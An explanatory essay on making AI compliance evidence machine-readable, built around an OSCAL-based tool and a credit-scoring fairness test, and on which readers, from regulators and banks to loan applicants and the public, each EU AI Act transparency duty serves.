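# Machine-Readable and Human-Readable Evidence of AI Compliance: Who Can Audit It, and How to Report to Both Regulators and the Public

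## What machine-readable compliance evidence is, and who is said to be left out

Compliance evidence is the set of records an organisation offers to show that a system meets a legal or standards requirement. For artificial intelligence, those requirements come from laws such as the European Union's AI Act and standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) objects that most teams still rely on risk registers, slide decks and hand-written reports, and that an auditor who asks for proof may receive something six months old. It proposes that the software that trains a model also write the evidence, in structured files that other software can check.

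One result from their test on a credit-scoring model looks roughly like this in JSON, a text format that pairs named fields with values (the field names here are simplified):

```json
"metric": "gender_disparate_impact",
"value": 0.818,
"minimum": 0.80
```

In plain language, the training data for this credit-scoring model showed the tested outcome in one gender at about 82 percent of the rate in the other, and the developer's policy requires at least 80 percent.

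The figure is a disparate impact ratio, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. A requirement written in a checkable form, such as this metric with a threshold, is called a control. The sentence is longer than the fragment because it adds context, such as what the system does and that the figure describes training data rather than lending decisions.

### The basic terms

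A schema is a published specification of the fields a file must contain and the kind of value each may hold. JSON schemas are themselves JSON files. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines them as documents that "describe and constrain other JSON documents". A schema for the fragment above might require text in the first field and numbers in the other two.

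Schema validation is the automatic comparison of a file with its schema. A file with the word "high" where a number belongs will fail, but one with the wrong number will pass, because validation checks the structure of the data and not whether its values are true. In the wording of the specification from JSON Schema (2022), it "asserts constraints on the structure of instance data". For example, a validator would accept either of the figures that the credit-scoring test gives for what appears to be the same gender ratio. The results table has 0.818, which clears the threshold, and the running text has 0.787, which does not.

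US law defines machine-readable data as data in a format that a computer can easily process "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost" (44 U.S.C. § 3502(18)). FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, used this definition in RFC-0024, an early 2026 proposal to move its security paperwork into structured files.

Material is human-readable if its intended readers can understand it without special software or training. This is independent of whether it is machine-readable. Open Data Handbook's *Machine readable* gives the example of a table inside a PDF, which is easy for people to read but hard for software, while both can easily read the same table in a spreadsheet. Because the definition depends on the intended readers, a file can be human-readable to an engineer but not to a loan applicant.

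### A claim in one sentence

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues built their format on OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a US government standard for writing controls and assessment results as structured data. They tried it on the credit-scoring model and on a model that marks anatomical structures in CT scans. Each run produces a folder of files, called an evidence bundle, that includes the test results, a list of failures to fix, a software inventory and digital fingerprints of the data. In their limitations section, they concede that the format serves engineers and regulators, and that "a parallel human-readable layer is needed for public accountability".

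The paper does not go on to describe how such a layer would be designed, who would write it, or how it would be kept consistent with the files. For professional readers, however, the authors expect viewers that turn the files into an interactive risk register, so that an auditor need not read raw JSON. Even the sentence's claim about regulators is partly a forecast, since the authors expect regulators to process the files automatically only once official guidance or an assessment body's procedure recognises the format.

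The lead author founded Venturalítica, the company that maintains the software, so the concession that its reach is limited is at least not self-serving. The concession is also untested, because the two trials measured whether the software produced valid evidence and involved no readers.

The authors do not argue for their sentence, but the argument behind it is easy to reconstruct:

1. A record makes an organisation accountable only to readers who can judge it.
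2. Judging a structured file takes software tools and expertise.
3. The public has neither.

If all of that is true, structured files alone cannot make an organisation accountable to the public. The obvious addition is a public version, meaning a human-readable account of the evidence for people outside the company and the regulator.

The point about tools is the weakest part, because JSON is plain text and a viewer that helps an auditor could help anyone. Expertise is a harder problem, and putting the file into sentences solves only some of it. To judge the 0.818 above, a reader has to know that the 0.80 comes from the Four-Fifths Rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued in 1978. A plain-language summary can mention the rule, but the reader still has to decide whether an American hiring guideline is the right standard for European credit.

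"The public" also ranges from statisticians and consumer lawyers to people who have never come across a ratio of rates. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that investors, governments, civil society organisations and AI researchers make different decisions and need different information for them, so no single report will satisfy everyone. (Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on company disclosure, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.) If they are right, a single parallel layer for "the public" will not meet the needs of a good part of it.

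### Software, audiences and intermediaries

The case for structured evidence rests on speed and scale. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that compliance with AI law will "only realistically be achieved computationally". An AI product may contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and its developers change it constantly, so it has probably changed by the time human assessors finish reviewing it. Manual work is also expensive. Marino and Lane cite an estimate that compliance with the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of a system's total cost.

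A proposed program with two parts would take over most of this work. An Inspector takes in all legally relevant information about a system and diagnoses any breach. A Mechanic then attempts a repair, for instance by filtering a dataset or retraining a model, and the cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no breach. The Mechanic could belong to the developer and the Inspector to an auditing firm or a regulator, which would provide an outside check.

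This design produces very little for anyone else to read. A diagnosis of a breach must be detailed enough for the Mechanic to use, but when the system is compliant the Inspector "need not output anything" beyond an empty return value. That makes sense for keeping a fast-changing system within the law, but a member of the public would have to take the silence on trust. Marino and Lane acknowledge other weak points. Nobody has a settled method for verifying information from an untrusted supplier without direct access to it. And if compliance has grey areas, as some of the scholars they cite believe, a program that returns yes or no loses much of its value.

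In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose "AI nutrition labels", structured records meant to work across borders. The labels are JSON or YAML files with standard fields for bias, energy use and the origin of data, which each country could compare with its own thresholds. A short example for a healthcare triage aid lists a disparate impact ratio of 0.87, a carbon figure for its training and a warning that the aid is not validated for children.

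AI labels take their name from food packaging, which shoppers read for themselves. Wasi and colleagues criticize most existing AI labels for being mainly human-readable and lacking a standard schema. They describe the structure of JSON and YAML as human-readable, but only in the programmer's sense that the files are ordinary text. They also expect "explainable and accessible reporting" to increase public trust, but they support this by citing a software company's page about its own labels. Their case for interoperability is therefore much stronger than their case that the public benefits.

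Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people who are informed enough to question it and willing to do so. They write that a typical audience lacks the time and expertise. They draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry.

Their most awkward example for advocates of openness is the 2050 Calculator, a UK government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that publishing the model made people less inclined to contest its results, as if being open source were itself a reason to believe them. Developers can lack expertise too. One who worked on Pensim2, a UK pensions model, admitted in an interview to having no idea where some of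 its parameters came from.

The evidence about outsiders is thin, since it consists of what one model's developers noticed, and nobody measured how the public reacted. Still, the argument supports the view that a structured file achieves little without capable readers. It also suggests that a well-written public version could fail as the 2050 Calculator did, by winning trust from people who never examine it.

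A further reply is that most of the public need not read the files, because intermediaries (researchers, journalists, campaign groups or software tools) can read them on its behalf. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) report in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that Nieuwenhuizen, who studied the Dutch register of government algorithms, concluded that registers should aim at intermediaries if the goal is external accountability. The public might then be well served even if almost everyone lacked the tools and expertise to read the files. The structured file might even be the better format for this purpose, because a researcher comparing two hundred lenders needs figures in fixed fields far more than two hundred readable summaries.

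Peljto and colleagues think a register could serve both general readers, who would read a short entry, and technical readers, who would follow a reference from that entry to structured documentation of the model. Neither of the two European register standards they compared has a field for such a reference.

### What a reader has to be able to do

Much of this disagreement comes from using "accountability" for several different things at once. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, object to a similar slide in talk about transparency, where people treat seeing a system as if it were the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. It helps to separate what a reader must be able to do before a record makes anyone accountable to that reader:

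1. obtain the record;
2. understand it;
3. check it against something independent of the organisation that produced it;
4. act on the result.

A human-readable layer directly affects people's ability to understand the evidence. Whether it improves their other abilities depends on who publishes it, what comes with it and what rights its readers have.

Suppose a bank uses the credit-scoring model above and refuses someone a loan. In the AI Act's terms, the company that developed the model and sells it under its own name is the provider. The bank is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The applicant is an affected person, someone the system helps to make a decision about.

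The applicant's first difficulty is obtaining any evidence. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues' software saves the evidence bundle in a local folder, and the format includes no mechanism for sending it to the bank, let alone its customers. FedRAMP's proposal requires human-readable versions, but only for FedRAMP itself or an agency that asks.

An applicant who does obtain the record may need more than plain wording to understand it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report "positive" rates of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men, without stating whether a positive is a good credit risk or a bad one. If a summary repeated those figures in clear English, a woman applying for a loan would still not know whether they were in her favour.

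Checking the evidence is harder still. Wasi and colleagues distinguish between integrity and truthfulness. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a figure since the developer signed it, which is integrity, but not that the developer ran a fair test. They want independent auditors to check truthfulness by repeating the evaluation on the same data.

Ordinary readers rarely have the data, and there may be good reasons to withhold it. For example, Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* argues that Facebook's News Feed algorithm would reveal nothing without the data, and that asking for the data would violate users' privacy. Credit records raise the same problem, so a credit applicant may have to rely on someone with privileged access to do the checking, and will want to know who that person was and who paid them.

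To act on the result, the applicant needs somebody who has to respond, such as a bank that will reconsider, a regulator that takes complaints or a court. Without one, an applicant can read and understand the record, find a real error in it, and still not get the loan.

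## Finding out which reader each legal duty serves

A refused loan applicant can demand only the information that some law entitles her to. The EU AI Act sets several narrow transparency duties, each with its own recipient, rather than a general duty to everyone. A document that satisfies one duty may be useless for another. Anyone who has to meet these duties, or judge whether a company has met them, should therefore start by listing each duty with its intended reader.

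The list of duties has to come from the current text, because an amending regulation changed the Act in July 2026. The European Commission publishes a consolidated version, article by article, on its AI Act Service Desk. The table below covers high-risk systems, whose uses are permitted but subject to the Act's strictest rules. Annex III lists such uses, including credit scoring. A notified body is an outside organisation with official authority to certify products.

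| Duty | Intended reader | Standard of wording or format | Does the public see it? | Starting date for Annex III uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 11, Annex IV) | Authorities and notified bodies | "clear and comprehensive form" | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Logs (Art. 12) | Provider and deployer; authorities on request | Automatic recording, no set format | No | 2 December 2027 |
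| Instructions for use (Art. 13) | Deployers | "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers" | Usually, through the database | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a system is in use (Art. 26(11)) | Affected persons | None | Only the people concerned | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Art. 86) | An affected person who asks | "clear and meaningful" | Only the person who asks | 2 August 2026, on paper |
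| Database entry (Arts. 49 and 71, Annex VIII) | General public | "user-friendly" and "machine-readable" | Usually | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Access for rights bodies (Art. 77) | Equality bodies and similar authorities | "accessible language and machine-readable format" | No | 2 August 2026 |
| Confidentiality (Art. 78) | Binds authorities and notified bodies | Protects trade secrets and source code | Limits what the public sees | 2 August 2025 |

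The Act requires machine-readable information in the public database, but it sets no file format for the main document that regulators read. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues assumed nearly the reverse, that structured files serve regulators and the public needs prose.

### Files for authorities

Under the European Commission's text of Article 11, a provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It must show that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include test reports that the responsible people have signed and dated, and the metrics the provider used to look for discriminatory effects. The disparate impact ratio of 0.818 from the credit-scoring test belongs among these metrics.

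"Clear and comprehensive" describes something that a trained person can read. An evidence bundle could supply much of the content, and a regulator might prefer figures in fixed fields, but a provider that submitted only JSON would have to argue that it was clear. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The Act leaves open whether that form will be a structured file.

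A credit-scoring model may go on sale before anyone outside the company has read its documentation, because providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for the public database, the European Commission asks for a notified body's certificate only where a system uses biometrics. A regulator can request the documentation later.

Logs serve providers and deployers as well as the authorities, who can ask for them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the provision, lists three purposes for them: spotting situations in which an AI system becomes a risk, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. Article 26 in the European Commission's edition requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial services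 law already requires.

The regulator's access is broad but has limits. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 74, an authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess the system, and only after testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient. Article 78, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the Commission, the authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. According to Recital 167 in the Act's preamble, the purpose is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

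Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, find similar tiers of access in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, where sensitive information goes to narrow audiences under confidentiality and the public gets a summary of the training content. A journalist therefore cannot count on a regulator to pass on an evidence bundle. But Article 78 covers information that people obtain while applying the Act, so it does not stop a provider from publishing its own files.

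The 2026 amendments improved access for national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. These bodies could already request documentation "in accessible language and format". Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they now request it from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and must receive it in "accessible language and machine-readable format". An equality body could load lenders' figures into a spreadsheet and still expect an explanation it can follow. The Act thus treats accessible language and machine-readable format as compatible, even for a professional reader.

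The same regulation creates one new source of public information. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, must publish its decisions on breaches, with the names of the parties and any penalties. The Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A bank's credit-scoring model will usually fall outside that group.

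### The usual mistake about Article 13

Article 13, "Transparency and provision of information to deployers", covers the information a company gives its customers, such as a manual. Some people mistake it for the Act's public transparency rule because its heading begins with "Transparency". A company that does so may believe that writing the manual also informs the public.

In the European Commission's text, Article 13 is clearly meant to serve deployers. It requires the system to be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions to be comprehensible to them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's definition of "instructions for use" as information from the provider "to inform the deployer". The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72* likewise describes the purpose as helping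 deployers meet their own obligations.

The contents fit that reader. A bank needs to know how accurate the model is, what conditions reduce its accuracy, what hardware it requires, how staff should oversee it and how to collect its logs. An applicant might care about accuracy but will find nothing about how to contest a refusal.

The mistake is easy to make because the public can often read these instructions. Providers of most Annex III systems must upload them to the EU database, so a company can truthfully say that it has published its Article 13 information. But the legal test is still whether a deployer can understand the wording. Instructions that are clear to a bank's risk department but incomprehensible to an applicant comply with Article 13, even when they are published online.

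### What an affected person receives

The Act gives the applicant two rights against the bank. The first is the right to be notified. Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell them that they are subject to its use. The provision does not prescribe any wording, so one sentence on a loan form might be enough. It also does not require the bank to name the system or its provider.

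The second right is an explanation on request. The European Commission's text of Article 86 entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
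- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law may already provide the same right.

The third condition is broad, since it depends on what the person considers harmful. But the explanation covers only one decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A woman who suspects discrimination would also want to know how the model treats women as a group, but the wording of Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to that information. Her explanation could therefore omit the 0.818 figure even if it is correct, relevant and held by the regulator.

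Because of the last condition, older laws may often apply instead of Article 86. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers fully automated decisions. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing.

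The GDPR also sets a stricter standard for wording than the AI Act. Article 12 requires companies to inform people in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". The people whose data the company processes must be able to understand the text, whereas Article 13 of the AI Act requires that a business customer can. In its 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex mathematical formula would not be a sufficient explanation. A raw evidence file would presumably be insufficient too.

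Article 12 of the GDPR, which requires plain language, also allows companies to add standardised icons to their privacy information. Those icons must be machine-readable when they appear on a screen.

### A database that must be both readable and machine-readable

The EU database of high-risk systems is the closest thing in the Act to a general public record. Under the European Commission's text of Article 71, the database's public information "shall be accessible and publicly available in a user-friendly manner" and "should be easily navigable and machine-readable". A web page that people can search but software cannot process would not meet both standards, and neither would a bare file for download.

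The second sentence is weaker than the first, because EU legislation normally uses "shall" for obligations and "should" for aims. The recital on the database, in the version on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* page, adds that the information should be "understandable" and describes a free service with keyword searches for the general public. The word "understandable" does not appear in the article itself. Neither passage prescribes a schema.

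The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires a provider to enter the system's name and purpose, a "basic and concise" description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, a declaration of compliance, and usually the instructions for use. It has no field for test results. Where a notified body is involved, the provider must also enter a scanned copy of that body's certificate, which is an odd requirement for a machine-readable database because a scan is an image of a page.

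An optional field holds a web address for additional information. A provider that writes a public version of its evidence could link to it there, along with the structured files.

Some entries give the public less information. Article 49, in the European Commission's edition, puts entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that only authorities can open. Safety components of critical infrastructure go into national registers. Providers who conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk must still register it, but under the amending regulation they no longer have to summarise their reasons. They state only which legal condition they rely on, and an authority can ask for the full assessment. The amending regulation's preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", yet the amendment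 removes the one field in which the public could have read the provider's reasoning.

A larger gap is that private deployers don't have to register their use of a high-risk system, although the recital invites them to do so voluntarily. Public bodies must register their use, with a summary of their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring must also carry out a fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 and report the results to its market surveillance authority, but nobody has to publish a summary.

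*Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, the front page of the European Commission's database, advertises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". That overstates what the law requires, since an applicant could search for her bank and find nothing. She would need the name of the model, which the bank does not have to include in its notice. The bank could fix this at almost no cost by adding the web address of the provider's database entry to the notice.

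### California requires publication without a format

Two Californian laws, both in effect since 1 January 2026, require AI developers to publish information. SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest must publish a framework on their websites that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new model. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including a high-level summary of the datasets.

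Both laws require developers to publish documents for the public, which the AI Act does not do for its technical documentation. But neither sets a schema, so someone comparing ten developers would have to read ten differently organised documents. The two laws also lack a plain-language rule like the GDPR's. SB 53 requires developers to publish "clearly and conspicuously", which helps people find a document more than it helps them understand it.

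California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows. The public therefore learns that something is missing. The AI Act has no similar rule for its database. A conventional credit-scoring model would fall outside both Californian laws because it is neither a frontier model nor generative.

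### When the European duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

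Material from earlier in 2026 gives August 2026 as the deadline for Annex III uses, which was correct at the time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, told deployers to plan for that date "unless the law is formally amended". The amendment took effect six days before the deadline.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the duties on documentation, logs, instructions and notice. The registration duty, the database and the right to an explanation are elsewhere in the Act, so they keep the general starting date of 2 August 2026, given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Future of Life Institute accordingly dates Article 86 to August 2026 and Article 26 to December 2027. Read literally, the Act has allowed an applicant to demand an explanation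 since August 2026, but does not require her bank to tell her before December 2027 that an AI system was involved.

It is doubtful whether the right can be used before then, and the amending regulation does not settle the question. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring model is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that the legislators postponed three sections by name and did not include Article 86.

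Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A developer that sells a scoring model to one bank in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged design to other banks for years without taking on the high-risk duties. If public authorities are the intended users, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

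An applicant refused today would do better to cite the GDPR or consumer credit law. Article 113 of the consolidated text is the safest reference for dates, since even careful guides contain mistakes. For example, the Future of Life Institute's page for Article 78 gives the date as August 2026, a year later than Article 113 does.

### One credit-scoring model and its readers

Suppose a company first sells a credit-scoring model in 2028, and a bank uses it to refuse a loan. The table shows what each reader can obtain under the AI Act.

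| Reader | Can obtain | From whom | Has no right to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, usually the national financial supervisor | Technical documentation, logs, test data and the bank's fundamental rights assessment | Provider and bank | Source code, unless other checks prove insufficient |
| Bank | Instructions for use, with accuracy figures and known risks | Provider | The full technical documentation |
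| Rejected applicant | A notice, and an explanation on request | Bank | Test results, or the name of the model |
| General public | The database entry, including the instructions for use | Provider, through the Commission | A list of the banks that use the model |
| Researcher | The same as the general public | Provider, through the Commission | Technical documentation, logs or test data |

The Act serves researchers worst relative to what they could do with the evidence. They have the skills to check a disparate impact ratio, but the Act gives them the same access as any other member of the public. The law firm Steptoe explains in *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* that anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Those grounds are hard to find without the test data.

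The table changes if the bank builds the model itself. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The bank would then owe both sets of duties and would have to register the model, so the applicant could find the bank's name in the database.

Whether anyone besides the regulator sees the figure of 0.818 depends largely on the provider's judgement. The figure would appear in the technical documentation, which the regulator could read. The bank would receive it only if the provider thought it belonged in the instructions, because Article 13 requires information about training data and about performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". The public and the researcher see the same instructions. If the provider leaves the figure out, the regulator may be the only outsider who can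 ask for it.

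## Producing evidence that software can read

The gender ratio of 0.818 comes from a test in which software wrote the compliance evidence while training a model. In the method Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose, a compliance officer first writes the checks into a policy file. A developer then adds two commands to the training script, one to start recording and one to run the checks. The software has saved the evidence bundle by the time the script finishes.

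### The documents in OSCAL

OSCAL divides compliance work into several kinds of document. The OSCAL term for each kind is a "model", which has nothing to do with machine learning. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues list six:

| OSCAL model | What it contains | What it could hold for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of controls | Every control a company has derived from the AI Act |
| Profile | The controls that apply in one context | The controls for credit-scoring systems |
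| Component definition | How one tool or system meets particular controls | How a bias-testing tool meets the gender control |
| Assessment plan | What to test, when, and against which criteria | A gender ratio of at least 0.80, before training |
| Assessment results | Measured values, times and verdicts | 0.818, pass |
| Plan of action and milestones | Failed controls that someone has to fix | The failed age check |

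A team can write any of them in JSON, XML or YAML (an indented text format) and store it with the source code, so that every change is recorded.

NIST's *Layers and Models*, a guide from the US standards agency that develops OSCAL, lists two more. A system security plan describes how a whole system meets its controls. A control mapping records how requirements in different frameworks relate, such as whether one is equivalent to another or covers only part of it.

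The paper surprisingly omits the control mapping. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues chose OSCAL over a new format partly because one file can refer to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which would spare a company from preparing separate paperwork for each. But a file can cite all three frameworks without showing that one test satisfies them all. The team could use a control mapping to state that claim explicitly, so that an auditor could dispute it.

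### The 16 added properties

OSCAL lets authors attach named properties to a control, but it has no standard ones for things like a fairness metric. The paper adds 16, which fall into four groups:

- What to measure: the metric, the comparison operator, the threshold, the target (a dataset, a model or the whole system) and the method (automated, manual or both).
- When to measure it and how to respond: the phase of the system's life, the time window, the severity of the control and the enforcement mode.
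- Why the control exists: links to a risk, a planned treatment of that risk, a company policy and an objective.
- Why the threshold is acceptable: a justification, a criterion for accepting the remaining risk and a reference to any consultation with stakeholders.

The last group would help outsiders most, because a threshold of 0.80 is a choice and these fields record who made it and why. According to the paper, including them obliges developers to name the source of each threshold. The software appears to require less, since Venturalítica's *Policy Authoring Guide* lists a metric, a threshold and an operator as required for every control but does not mention the justification.

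Other OSCAL tools can open a file with these properties because they ignore any they do not recognise, but they cannot run the checks. The policy file gives only the name of a metric, and the formula is in Venturalítica's own library, so two tools could read the same policy and calculate "disparate impact" differently. Making evidence comparable between companies would require standardising the formulas as well as the file format.

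### Policy, evidence and enforcement

The architecture has three layers. The policy layer holds the controls, normally in two files. One file is for checks on the data before training, under Article 10 of the AI Act, and the other is for checks on the trained model, under Article 15.

Someone first has to turn the law's wording into requirements, and software can now help with this. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that reads a system's documentation, determines its risk level and drafts requirements that cite the Act. The tool produced 250 requirements for two open-source systems. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37, and the majority judged nearly all of them correct and complete. However, the tool could fill in only about six of the 44 facts it looks for in each system's documentation.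 The study also did not test whether software could check the requirements, and a person still has to decide, for example, that avoiding discrimination means a ratio of 0.80.

The evidence layer consists of seven probes, small programs that run alongside the training script. They record:

1. the structure of the training code and the library functions it uses;
2. digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model;
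3. an inventory of the installed software packages;
4. a fingerprint of the computing environment;
5. the hardware and peak memory use;
6. an estimate of carbon emissions;
7. whether the script ran the policy checks at all.

Venturalítica's *API Reference* assigns each probe to an article of the AI Act, but some probes match their articles only loosely. It links the software inventory to Article 13, which requires instructions for use, but a bank can't learn how to use a credit-scoring model from a list of packages. It also links carbon emissions to Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company should use the labels to organize its evidence, not as proof that it has met those articles.

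The enforcement layer reads each control, calculates the metric, compares the result with the threshold and writes the OSCAL results file.

The software can also turn the bundle into prose. In Venturalítica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the credit-scoring example, a language model reads the saved files and drafts the technical documentation that Annex IV of the Act requires. This gives regulators something they can read, although somebody has to check that the draft matches the files. The walkthrough has no equivalent step for the public.

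### One control, field by field

The paper prints part of a policy file with the gender control from the credit-scoring example. It contains these fields:

| Field | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Control ID | `credit-data-bias` | Gives results and fixes a name to refer to |
| Description | Gender disparate impact, Four-Fifths Rule | Explains the control to people |
| Metric | `disparate_impact` | Selects the function to run |
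| Operator and threshold | `>=` and `0.8` | Passes any ratio of 0.8 or more |
| Threshold justification | EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978) | Names the source of the 0.8 |
| Risk acceptance criterion | At least 0.80 after mitigation | Sets how much disparity may remain after a fix |
| Severity | `high` | Ranks the control for reports |
| Lifecycle phase | `training` | Applies the check to the training data |
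| Enforcement mode | `block` | Stops the script on failure |
| Risk ID | `R-042` | Points to an entry in the company's risk register |
| Treatment ID | `T-017` | Points to the planned response to that risk |

None of the machine-read fields in this excerpt makes the software compare genders. The full policy in Venturalítica's walkthrough has an extra field for that. The developer then matches the word "gender" to a dataset column, in this case "Personal status and sex", which evidently covers more than gender. The match is made in the training script, so a reader who has only the policy file cannot tell which column the software used.

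The comparison operator also varies. The excerpt accepts a ratio of exactly 0.8, whereas the paper's results table and the walkthrough require more than 0.8. This does not affect a result of 0.818, but it would change the outcome for a result of exactly 0.8.

The policy file also does not follow the official structure of an OSCAL assessment plan. The OSCAL Foundation's outline requires a plan to include a `reviewed-controls` section and a reference to a system security plan. The example has neither and lists its controls under a heading that is not in the outline. A newer example from Venturalítica, published with version 0.6.10 of the software, uses the official heading but still omits the reference. The paper reports schema validation for the software's output files but not for the input policy. A company that expects another OSCAL tool to read its policies should validate them too.

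### What happens when a control fails

Suppose the gender ratio were 0.65. The software would record the measurement as an "observation" and the verdict, "not satisfied", as a "finding". It would then create a risk entry with the metric, value, threshold and affected groups, and add an open item to the plan of action.

The links in the control let a reader trace the number back to the reason for the test. In the paper's 0.65 example, the failed check leads to a treatment (reweighting the data by group), then to a risk (gender discrimination in credit approval), an objective (non-discriminatory credit decisions) and finally a policy (the Four-Fifths Rule). An auditor could follow that chain without interviewing the people who wrote the code.

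The enforcement mode determines what the training script does after a failure. In `monitor` mode it logs the failure and continues, in `warn` mode it also sends an alert, and in `block` mode it stops. Blocking protects more against carelessness than against bad faith, because the developer controls the script and could lower the threshold and run it again. An auditor who receives the policy's version history would be able to see the change.

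According to Venturalítica's guide, a control is "silently skipped" by default if the script does not supply the data it needs, which makes the omission harder to notice than a failed control. A strict mode raises an error instead. It turns on automatically on servers that test each code change, but developers have to enable it on their own computers. The checking function also accepts metrics that the developer calculated elsewhere. The software compares these metrics with the threshold but does not recalculate them from the data.

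Two other proposals handle missing evidence better. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (2026) marks each control as pass, fail or incomplete. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a digital licence for AI systems. If required evidence is missing, the software cannot grant the licence and must deny the application or refer it to a person. Both proposals are designs rather than tested products, but a team could adopt the principle today by using strict mode for every run that produces evidence.

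### The credit-scoring test

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues ran their main test on the German Credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 records with 20 features each, which dates from 1994. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of one of two outcomes. The policy had five controls:

| Stage | Control | Result | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
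| Before training | Balance between the two outcomes | 0.429 | More than 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender disparate impact | 0.818 | More than 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age disparate impact | 0.286 | More than 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender demographic parity difference | 0.012 | Less than 0.10 | Pass |

The failed age check means that the rate of the tested outcome in one age group was about 29 percent of the rate in another. The paper does not say which groups it compared, or why the threshold is 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender. The walkthrough's policy file gives no justification for the age control either. Making the justification field mandatory could close this kind of gap.

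The authors note that training would have stopped at this point in `block` mode. It evidently continued, since there are results from after training. To reduce gender bias, they gave each record a weight according to its gender $g$ and outcome $y$:

$$w_{g,y} = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

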